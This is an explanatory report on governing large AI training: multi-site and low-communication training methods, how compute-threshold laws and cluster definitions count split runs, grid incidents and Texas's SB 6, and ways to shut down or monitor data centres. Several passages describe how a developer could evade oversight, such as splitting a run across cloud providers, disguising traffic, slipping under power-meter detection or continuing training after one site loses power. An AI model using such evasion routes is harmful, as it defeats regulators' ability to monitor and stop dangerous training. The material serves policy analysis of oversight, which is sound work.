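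The critical batch size is the least certain number, because nobody has published a run close to this size. If it were half as big, each batch would take 2.4 seconds and the exchanges would add about 9% to the run. The developer could bring that back to around 5% by doubling the links' capacity.

A step that repeats every five seconds would also be harder for an inspector to detect with a power meter. Its frequency is about 0.2 cycles a second, below the range of 0.3 to 1.7 searched by the tracker that Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested. Inspectors would have to widen the search unless the work inside each site had a faster rhythm of its own.

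### Why companies still prefer one campus

Epoch AI concluded that the 10 GW run was feasible but that companies would rather avoid it. Spreading a run across sites requires extra permits and adds the risk of broken links, and engineers have to coordinate saved copies, schedules and exchanges between sites. The developer also needs skilled workers at each site and permission to lay fibre across state lines. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, as well as new methods that might need constant communication and so not work across those sites.

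Limits on power supply favor splitting training across several sites. Utilities hesitate to build lines and plants for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, and they could more easily find new users for several smaller connections. Even the highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Epoch AI therefore expected companies to make each site as large as they could and to link sites when they had no better option. For training runs above 10 GW, it expected networks of sites that each draw from a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

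Construction plans fit that forecast so far. The largest planned site in the United States would have about 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028, so a developer that wanted to use 10 GW for one training run that year would need several sites.

### Exchanging updates less often

Developers can also reduce communication between sites. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It adapts federated learning, a way to train a model on many people's devices without collecting their data.

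With DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy on many batches before it exchanges anything. The sites then average how far their copies have moved since the last exchange:

Δ = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (θ_old − θₘ)

M is the number of sites, θ_old is the parameters they shared after the last exchange, and θₘ is site m's current parameters. An "outer optimiser" uses Δ as if it were a gradient to update the shared model. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates, which produces a much better model than simply averaging the copies.

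DiLoCo's inventors found that sites could process up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At 4.8 seconds per batch, that would be one exchange every 40 minutes. But each site's copy of the model diverges from the others between exchanges, and the loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting the training computing by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that training across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a centralised run to get the same result.

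DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but still sends the whole model at once, so the links must handle a large burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The sites continue training while a fragment is being sent.

Both versions make every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google team removed that requirement in April 2026. A central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors, collects a fragment from whichever sites are ready and waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, then sends back an updated fragment, while the sites keep training without waiting for it.

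| Method | What the sites exchange | If one site fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The full gradient after every batch | The others wait |
| DiLoCo | The full model's changes after many batches | The others wait at the next exchange |
| Streaming DiLoCo | One fragment at a time | The others wait |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | One fragment at a time, through a synchroniser | The others continue |

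Douillard and colleagues simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, each of which broke down about once a year, so a chip failed roughly every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could drop broken machines and continue. Models of up to 9 billion parameters scored about the same on standard tests whichever method was used to train them.

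*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the announcement of the method, reports that the team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing connections between data centres can provide these speeds. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. However, the model had less than 1% as many parameters as Meituan's LongCat-2.0, so the test doesn't show that the method works for the largest models.

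Researchers are still looking for ways to avoid the loss of quality. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) allows the copies to differ slightly after each exchange, which reduces waiting and makes training less sensitive to broken connections. Its models learned about as well as DiLoCo's in some tests and slightly less well in others. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), published a month later, still treats the poorer combination of the sites' work as a consequence of communicating less.

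Decoupled DiLoCo also makes a run harder to stop. If a government cut the power to one site, a conventional run would stall, but a run using Decoupled DiLoCo would continue at the other sites with less computing capacity.

### What companies have done

Google has trained models across several data centres since its first Gemini models. It reported grouping its TPU chips into "superpods" of 4,096 and using data parallelism between superpods in different data centres. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues note that neither company has published how far apart the data centres are.

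Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across two to four neighbouring buildings, possibly all on its campus in New Albany, Ohio, with a total draw of 20 to 200 MW. A satellite analyst would probably count such a group as one site. In May 2025, Nvidia tested a much longer link, using data parallelism to train a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Microsoft has gone furthest in connecting distant data centres. In November 2025 it announced that it had linked its new Fairwater data centre in Atlanta to the first Fairwater site in Wisconsin. The two are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs were quickly outgrowing the power and space of any single site. The company's network for AI traffic, the AI WAN, is meant to let several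 sites work on one job.

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company put the second site so far away because of the land and power available in each place. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for the network, some of it new and some bought years ago and repurposed. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said training the newest models would take more than two data centres.

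Microsoft made the announcement before the network could do much of this. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports that the first Wisconsin building began operating on April 16, 2026. In July the building had 369 MW of IT power and about 446,000 H100-equivalents, and its likely users were OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's two announcements name no finished model that it trained across both sites, so they are better evidence of its plans than of completed training.

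By late 2026, equipment makers were treating links between data centres as a separate market, which they call "scale-across" networking. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, names Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies working on it. Smaller companies can buy the equipment too. *Scale-across AI*, a case study by the network supplier DriveNets, describes how the cloud company WhiteFiber joined two data centres 83 km apart into one cluster.

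### How laws count a divided run

Lawmakers use compute thresholds to identify potentially dangerous models before anyone has tested them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Both thresholds apply regardless of where the chips are.

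President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the training took place. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, but only if the machines were in a single data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At 8-bit precision, that is about 50,000 H100s.

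In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule to carry out the order. It kept the computing threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the link-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre.

A training run on 100,000 H100s working at 30% of their peak speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days. If the developer split the run among 20 sites of 5,000 chips, each site would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is half the EU threshold, and would have a tenth of the capacity in the executive order's cluster definition.

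| Rule | What it counts | Limit | Does it cover the divided run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All computing used to train the model | 10²⁵ operations | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | All computing used to train the model, including fine-tuning | 10²⁶ operations | Yes, after about 20 days |
| 2023 order, model test | All computing used to train the model | 10²⁶ operations | Yes, after about 20 days |
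| 2023 order, cluster test | Capacity in one data centre | 10²⁰ operations per second | No |
| 2024 proposal, cluster test | Capacity joined by fast links | 10²⁰ operations per second | Only if the links between sites are fast enough |

Low-communication training would be a particular problem for the 2024 definition, which relies on link speed. The links in Google's test were at most 5 gigabits per second, so its four regions would be separate clusters even though they trained one model. The fibre in Epoch AI's 10 GW design, however, is far faster than the definition's threshold of 300 gigabits per second. A regulator could therefore argue that the design's 23 sites form one cluster, although a company might reply that long-distance fibre isn't data-centre networking.

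Splitting a training run across sites avoids a cluster-capacity test only if each site is below the limit. The smallest of Epoch AI's 23 sites would have a capacity of about 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than five times the limit, so the operator would have to report all 23. The reports might not show that the sites were working together.

Rules that count a run's total computing have a different weakness, because the regulator can't measure the total at any single site and depends on the developer to add it up honestly. A list of clusters would help the regulator check the developer's figure, which is a good reason to have both kinds of rule. Low-communication training makes it slightly harder to avoid these rules by staying under the threshold, because it uses more computing than a centralised run to produce an equally good model.

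### Runs divided among cloud providers

A developer can rent chips from several companies instead of using its own sites. Kryś and colleagues worry that someone could avoid oversight by running parts of one training job at the same time with different cloud providers, which they call "compute structuring". Each provider would see only a modest customer and have no reason to report it.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter article, makes the same objection to rules that require data centres to check their customers' identities. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed that year, would have required checks only for customers using enough computing to train a model the bill covered. Checking everyone would be a huge burden, but if the limit is published, customers know how much computing they can use at each facility without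 being checked.

At the time, Hyperdimensional left open whether one training run would work across different types of chips or across data centres with different owners. Google's 2026 experiments combined two generations of its TPUs in one run, which partly answers the first question. The second remains open because Google owned all the chips.

Providers could look for divided training runs by recording how much data a customer's chips send and to which addresses. Kryś and colleagues expect this to be difficult unless providers share information with each other. Low-communication training methods make it harder still, because they produce less traffic and a customer could disguise the traffic's pattern. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try. Customer records like Xiamen's would help if a regulator could get them from every provider.

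### One coordinator or none

Epoch AI and Hyperdimensional both use "decentralised training" for any run across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues argue that policymakers should reserve the term for runs with no central coordinator, and call a run with one coordinator and many sites "distributed training". The technical methods overlap, but a regulator has a company to deal with only when the run has a coordinator.

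Most projects that call themselves decentralised still have some central point, such as a server that combines the updates or an organisation that assigns work and monitors the machines. In a full peer-to-peer network, participants would combine updates directly with each other, and newcomers could join without anyone's approval. Participants would use cryptographic proofs to show that they had done their share of the work. If some machines dropped out, the rest would reorganise and continue.

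A law based on total computing would still formally cover such a run, but these laws place duties on the developer, and it would be unclear who that was. The contributors might be in dozens of countries, and each might have supplied a tiny share of the computing.

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest of these runs so far had used about 1,000 times less computing than the leading models. Home internet connections are a severe limit. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years. DiLoCo and compression make training possible, but participants still spend time waiting to synchronise, which took 7 minutes after every 38 minutes or so of training in the INTELLECT-1 run.

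Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in the largest decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because the projects would struggle to attract enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein-simulation network Folding@home, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak, which is twice the EU's threshold but a fifth of California's.

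### Whether linked sites stay easy to see

The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think that worries about multi-site training are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, they point out that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a leading model, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers already know who rents large amounts of computing, and a government programme could help them share that information. Each site would still be too big to keep secret, and laying fibre between the sites would require large, easily noticed construction projects.

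The argument about size holds for any run like Epoch AI's example, in which the smallest site has 300 MW, thirty times the 10 MW at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. A developer could use much smaller sites, but they would complicate the network, and Epoch AI sees little benefit in them except concealment.

The argument about fibre is weaker. Microsoft reused cables it already owned, and Kryś and colleagues report that the United States has vast amounts of unused "dark fibre" that large cloud companies could use for training. Low-communication methods further reduce the need for new cables. Google's test used 2 to 5 gigabits per second to train a model with 12 billion parameters. If bandwidth needs grew in proportion to model size, Epoch AI's hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters would need 12 to 30 terabits per second. On Epoch AI's assumptions, one pair of fibres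 could carry that, whereas its own design needs about 120 pairs. Nobody has tried this at such a scale, but a foreign observer might not see any trenches being dug for new cables.

Reinforcement learning could weaken the argument about size as well. In this later stage of training, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to improve the model. Transformer notes that the chips exchange fewer updates than in pre-training, so the work is easier to spread out. The machines that generate answers can also use a slightly outdated copy of the model. In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement-learning run with more than 800 machines or groups of machines, generating answers took four times as much computing as updating the model, according to Epoch AI.

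Generating answers is a form of inference, so power readings at most of the sites in a multi-site reinforcement learning run would probably show no sign of training. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards its compute threshold, but a regulator checking the total would have to include sites that appeared to be only answering users' questions.

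## Cutting power to data centres: the 2024 Virginia incident and Texas's 2025 law

Cutting a data centre off from the grid may not halt a dangerous training run, because the computers can keep running on backup power. Data centres in Virginia have repeatedly left the grid by accident and switched to backup, and these accidents show that suddenly losing many data centres can also strain the grid. Grid operators can already order cuts to some large users, and a 2025 Texas law extends that authority to cover new data centres.

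### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, the line's protection system correctly cut off the fault within 42 milliseconds. Automatic controls at each end then tried three times to switch the line back on. This would have worked after a temporary fault, but the damage was permanent, so the attempts caused five more faults. Nearby customers had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

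About 1,500 MW of data centres left the grid when their own protective equipment, not the utility, switched them to backup power. About 1,260 MW of this dropped off at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first. NERC learned from the owners that many sites count voltage dips and, after a set number, typically three in a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The voltage had been low for a total of about a sixth of a second by the third dip, but the 1,260 MW did not return for hours.

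The grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC judged that neither rise had endangered the grid but warned that the risk would grow with the data centre industry.

PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia, reports another loss of about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand in February 2025 and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. That morning a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service, and 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand across PJM's region fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a drop of nearly 4%. Operators told power plants to reduce their output and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine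 minutes.

Texas has had similar trouble, mostly with cryptocurrency mines. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 26 events there between January 2023 and September 2025 in which mines dropped more than 100 MW of load during a voltage disturbance.

### Why a sudden loss of demand is dangerous

A grid has to produce almost exactly as much power as its customers use at every moment. If a gigawatt of demand disappears, the power plants are briefly producing a gigawatt too much, and the surplus makes their generators spin faster, which raises the frequency of the whole grid. Automatic controls then reduce the plants' output, but as POWER Magazine points out, a plant already at its minimum can't go any lower. If the frequency climbs too far, plants disconnect to protect their equipment, which can leave the grid short of power.

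Voltage is a more local problem. When lines suddenly carry much less power, their voltage tends to rise, which can damage equipment or, as in July 2026, cause more customers to disconnect from the grid. The total drop in demand therefore matters less than how much of it happens in one area.

Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but NERC's review of the 2024 incident found that they had not prepared for losing so much demand at once. Data centre operators had little reason to notice the problem, because their backup systems had worked as intended.

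### From advice to binding standards

NERC first advised grid companies to study how much demand a fault could remove and to agree with large users on how fast they may reconnect. In a later alert, it found that most grid companies still lacked adequate procedures for data centres. In May 2026 NERC issued its strongest kind of alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), whose seven actions include installing the faster power recorders that could help detect training. Grid companies had to report on their progress by August 3 but would face no penalty for ignoring the actions.

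Three of the other actions could also help with AI oversight. NERC advises grid planners to ask what each site will be used for, with AI training and inference as separate answers, and to ask for percentages if a site does both. It also wants planners to review a site again if its owner converts it to a significantly different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. Finally, it tells grid operators to set up direct communication with data centres and to send them instructions when an emergency threatens. If a government later wanted to stop a cluster quickly, the grid operator would at least already know whom to contact there.

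On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest loss, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for data centres by December 31. NERC's standards have not applied to data centres so far. The order also required NERC to propose a way to register the companies responsible, and NERC (2026) chose two new categories, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator.

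The draft standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would cover sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). In May, NERC had been planning to register sites from 20 MW. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November. But PJM's engineers expect NERC's first standards to omit the central question of how large a voltage dip a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting from the grid. NERC plans to address that in 2027.

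Regional operators and utilities have moved faster with their own "ride-through" rules, which require a data centre to stay connected through short disturbances. Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, compare several of them:

| Who sets the rule | What a data centre must do | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | Return to over 90% of its earlier demand within 2 seconds of the voltage recovering | Approved in July 2026 |
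| PJM | The same, and also hold its demand steady while frequency stays between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz | Proposed |
| MISO (central United States) | Return to over 90% within 1 second | Draft |
| Dominion (Virginia utility) | Stay connected through at least six reclosing attempts of 50–70 milliseconds | In force |
| AEP (utility group, including Indiana) | Stay connected through at least two voltage excursions in a row | In force |

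Dominion's rule closely matches the 2024 incident, which involved six voltage dips of 42 to 66 milliseconds. The Texas rule exempts sites that were running or had approval to start by November 14, 2025, and sites that had signed a connection agreement before then. Existing data centres may therefore be the most likely to drop off the Texas grid over the next few years.

All these rules are meant to stop data centres from leaving the grid abruptly, but an emergency order to disconnect a large cluster immediately would cause that to happen.

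### Senate Bill 6

Texas also wants to be able to make data centres use less power during shortages. In February 2021, a winter storm left millions of households without electricity for days while nearby factories kept running. The energy executive Travis Kavulla told Utility Dive that a law Texas passed in 2025 could prevent such an outcome. The law, *S.B. No. 6*, gives the grid operator, ERCOT, and the local utilities several ways to reduce a large user's demand.

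The first is for the worst emergencies, when supply can't meet demand. ERCOT then orders "firm load shed", and utilities cut off customers who would normally have uninterrupted service. Before a new customer connects to the high-voltage network, its utility must have a protocol and any necessary equipment "to allow the load to be curtailed during firm load shed". The utility must also confer with the customer, as far as it can, to coordinate the cut. These requirements cover customers who connected after December 31, 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas sites.

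The section of the law that sets this duty has no minimum size, although Utility Dive describes the duty as applying from 75 MW. The 75 MW threshold appears in a different section, on new or expanded connections at a single site, and the state regulator can lower it.

Customers above that limit must tell their utility about backup generators that can supply at least half of their demand. During a power shortage, ERCOT can have the utility require them to "either deploy the customer's on-site backup generating facilities or curtail load". Before doing so, ERCOT must use up nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market and give "reasonable notice" that an order may come. The law doesn't exempt anyone from pollution limits, so a site that has used up the generator hours its diesel permit allows may have to reduce its demand instead.

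ERCOT must also create a voluntary service that pays customers of 75 MW or more to cut their demand when it expects an emergency. Participants get at least 24 hours' notice and must keep their demand at the lower level until the emergency is over. Customers who already cut back when wholesale prices are high can't join, presumably because ERCOT would be paying them for something they would do anyway.

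A separate section of the law covers data centres that want to take power directly from an existing power plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study the plan, and the regulator, the Public Utility Commission, then has 60 days to decide. If the commission misses that deadline, the plan counts as approved. The commission can require the data centre to "reduce load during certain events".

| Power under the law | Who acts | When | May the chips keep running? |
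|---|---|---|---|
| Firm load shed | Utility, on ERCOT's order | Supply can't meet demand | Yes, on backup power |
| Backup or curtailment order | Utility, on ERCOT's direction | Market reserves are nearly used up | Yes, on backup power |
| Paid reduction | Customer, by contract | ERCOT expects an emergency; 24 hours' notice | Depends on the rules for the service |
| Condition on sharing a power plant | Public Utility Commission | Set when it approves the plan | Depends on the condition |

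None of these powers depends on what the computers are doing. ERCOT can't use them against a dangerous AI model when electricity is plentiful, and during a shortage it would have no reason to pick the site running that model over any other. A government would need separate legal authority to stop an AI system.

### Putting the law into practice

The Public Utility Commission has been writing the detailed rules. Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* describes a draft rule that repeats the duty to disclose backup generators and ERCOT's power to call on them. The commission approved the ride-through rules in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*).

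The commission has also used its authority over shared power plants. In a case about a data centre beside a wind farm, it decided that a second group of computers must shut down in an emergency along with the first, according to Utility Dive. The shutdown is meant to free the wind farm's power for other customers, and leaving the second group on would have defeated that purpose.

ERCOT's new batch process for connection requests adds another way to cut a data centre's power. Utility Dive reports that a data centre can connect if it agrees to let ERCOT reduce its demand whenever local lines are overloaded. A site with no grid connection has no grid supply for ERCOT to cut, and ERCOT confirmed that such a site would generally fall outside the process, though it might still have to register with the commission.

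PJM tried to go further than Texas with the plan that FERC mostly rejected in October. Under PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), new large users without their own power supply would have faced cuts at the first stage of an emergency, though they too could have switched to backup generators. In its June orders, FERC had asked grid operators for a gentler approach, with new transmission services for flexible large loads under which customers would accept occasional cuts as part of their contracts.

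### What keeps running after the grid is gone

When the grid's voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over at once. In one common design, each UPS uses a bank of batteries to power 2 to 5 MW of equipment. In another, small units of 3 to 4 kW sit in the racks. The batteries only have to last through a brief disturbance, or until the diesel generators start. A third type stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which powers the equipment while a diesel engine starts.

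These designs also differ in how they return to the grid. Battery systems usually switch back soon after the voltage recovers, unless a dip counter has locked them out. Flywheel systems typically need a person to switch them back.

The data centres that left the grid in Virginia therefore probably kept computing, and a Texas data centre that switched to backup power when ordered could do the same for as long as it had fuel. The largest training sites may have too few generators to meet their full demand. If so, cutting grid power would stop at least some of their chips, though the operator would choose which ones.

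### Disconnecting, throttling and stopping

Disconnecting a site from the grid is one way to reduce its demand. An operator can also throttle the chips, so they run more slowly and use less power, or stop the workload, which leaves the chips on but idle. To be sure that nothing is running, someone has to shut off every power supply, including batteries and generators.

| Action | Who can do it | Effect on the computing | With an on-site power plant |
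|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect from the grid | Utility or site operator | May continue on backup power | May continue for as long as there is fuel |
| Throttle the chips | Whoever runs the servers | Continues more slowly | The plant must reduce its output to match |
| Stop the workload | The developer or whoever runs the servers | Stops until someone restarts it | The plant suddenly has a surplus |
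| Shut off every supply | Site operator | Stops | Someone must also shut down the plant |

A grid operator cares only about how much power a site draws, so all four would satisfy an order to use less. An AI regulator would care which one the company chose. Throttling a training run would only delay it. Mughees and colleagues also list moving work to another site as a way a data centre can help the grid. A company that did this would comply with the power order while the training continued elsewhere. Even after a complete shutdown, the saved model would still be on disk, and someone could load it onto other chips.

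Different companies may also control different steps. At Abilene, for example, one company is the builder, another owns the chips and a third uses them. The utility can disconnect the site, but it has no access to the software and can't stop one training run while leaving everything else on.

An on-site power plant makes the threat of disconnection much weaker, but it also makes a sudden software stop harder on the equipment. When a job ends on a large grid, thousands of generators share the surplus power, whereas at an isolated site a few dozen turbines would have to absorb all of it. Without batteries or a way to export power, those turbines might trip, which would also cut power to the cooling system.

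### A gigawatt at a time

The three largest US sites of November 2026 are on three different grids. Amazon's New Carlisle site buys power from an AEP company in PJM's region, the Abilene site is in ERCOT's region, and the Memphis-area site is in the region of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). A shutdown would remove the demand from cooling as well as from IT equipment, so the table gives facility power, which is Epoch AI's estimate of IT power multiplied by 1.2 for New Carlisle and by 1.2 to 1.4 for the other two sites.

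| Site | Grid operator | IT power | Whole facility at full power | Past sudden loss on that grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | PJM | 1,037 MW | About 1,240 MW | About 3,800 MW (July 2026) |
| Colossus 2 | TVA | 946 MW | 1,140–1,320 MW | Not known |
| Stargate Abilene | ERCOT | 824 MW | 990–1,150 MW | 1,500–1,700 MW (December 2022) |

Past losses of computing demand are a better guide here than planning limits, because in May 2026 NERC was still urging planners to work out how much of that demand their areas could safely lose.

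PJM could probably avoid a blackout if New Carlisle stopped abruptly, since it lost three times as much load in July 2026 without one. However, that loss was spread over many sites in Northern Virginia. Losing a gigawatt of load at one point in Indiana could raise local voltage more sharply, and other data centres nearby might disconnect in response.

Abilene's case is less clear. Its full demand is less than the demand Texas lost in 2022, when a fault in the west of the state affected about 400 facilities, many of them oil and gas sites. But the Texas grid is much smaller than the Eastern Interconnection, the linked network that includes both PJM and TVA, so the same loss would raise its frequency more. Abilene's own turbines can supply about a third of its needs. If they were running beforehand and shut down along with the data centre, the grid would lose only the other two-thirds of the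 demand.

At Colossus 2, the main difficulty would be on site. Most of its power comes from its own gas turbines, so TVA would lose much less than a gigawatt of demand, and the company would have to shut down its turbines and chips together.

Stopping the software first would not avoid the problem. Mughees and colleagues report that when a training job pauses, a facility's power draw can fall to 20–25% of its full level within seconds. At New Carlisle, cancelling one job that used the whole site could cut demand by 930 to 990 MW almost as fast as opening a breaker would.

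In an orderly stop, the developer would save the model if the authorities allowed it, then throttle the chips and stop them one group at a time, while the grid operator told power plants to reduce their output. The cooling would go off last. If demand fell by an illustrative 50 MW a minute, shutting down New Carlisle would take about 25 minutes. PJM plans to set actual limits in early 2027 on how fast data centres may change their demand. If the danger were great enough, a government might still prefer to cut all the power at once and accept the risk to the grid, but it would want the grid operator's advice first.

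### Several grids, several chains of command

If all three sites were side by side, shutting them down together would remove 3,400 to 3,700 MW of demand from one area, almost as much as Virginia lost in July 2026. In their actual locations, no grid operator would have to deal with more than about a third of that. Shutting down the other two sites also wouldn't affect the grid frequency in Texas, because its grid is separate from the eastern one. Smaller, more widely scattered sites would be even easier to shut down, since each could stop without much effect on its neighbours.

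The orders would be harder to coordinate. They would go through PJM and an Indiana utility for New Carlisle, ERCOT and a Texas utility for Abilene, and TVA and the local Memphis utility for Colossus 2. Senate Bill 6 applies only in Texas, and it may not cover all of the Abilene site, because the first buildings there were running months before the law's cut-off date for the shutoff equipment. Each grid operator would also need its own legal grounds for acting, and powers meant for electricity shortages may not cover a danger from AI.

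A training run split across the three sites could continue if only some of them lost power. For example, if PJM cut power immediately while lawyers in Texas argued over ERCOT's authority, a developer using a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo could keep training on its chips at Abilene. If the developer refused to stop the run, the authorities would need people at each site to shut down the generators as well as cutting grid power.

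## The draft treaty that would gather AI chips into monitored sites

Authorities would need people at fewer sites if governments first made owners gather their chips in a limited number of places. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which countries would bring almost all their AI chips into declared sites with inspectors. It was written by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that warns against building superhuman AI. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, this is the only one that would have countries gather their chips.

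The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do it safely, which could take decades. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so it wants the two countries to jointly lead a coalition. The team acknowledges that neither government has the political will for this yet and that the numbers in the draft are best guesses.

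### The limits

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training between 10²² operations and the ban | | Needs approval and may be monitored |
| Training run | Below 10²² operations | Free |
| Group of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored site |

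The ban on new training starts at 10²⁴ operations, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. Three other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison also ban training, starting at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

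Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, regulators would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

The limit on clusters follows from the limits on training. If 16 H100s run at half their peak 8-bit speed, they perform:

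16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that rate, 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. An owner with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore train small models, but a banned run would be impractical. The treaty would affect few hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job. The last condition covers multi-site training over slow links, which the US reporting rule proposed in 2024 would have missed.

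### From register to power-off

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, gather them in declared sites and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, how they are connected and, where possible, their serial numbers. Countries would update it at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so that nobody could report chips as broken and then use them in secret.

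Under the draft treaty, large data centres such as those in Abilene, Memphis and Ulanqab could stay where they are, under private ownership, if they accepted monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The treaty would therefore mainly reverse the spread of small sites. If a country still had too many sites to monitor, the coalition's technical body could tell it to merge some.

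Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared sites. They could use sealed cameras and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of an operator's declared jobs to check that the results match. For a training run between the limits, the developer would have to disclose its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

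If these methods couldn't show that a group of chips was obeying the rules, the operator would have to turn the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Checking that a chip is off is much simpler than working out what a running chip is doing, because a chip without power can't compute anything.

Under the treaty, officials would also track each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

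### What gathering would gain

Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW, enough power for about 100 H100s, but only 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. These figures include data centres without AI chips, so they overstate the number that would need inspectors, but they give an idea of the difference in scale. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. At that rate, the sites above 0.1 MW would need 20,000 to 60,000 inspectors, and those above 10 MW would need roughly 700 to 2,700. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, so there is a precedent for monitoring on the smaller scale.

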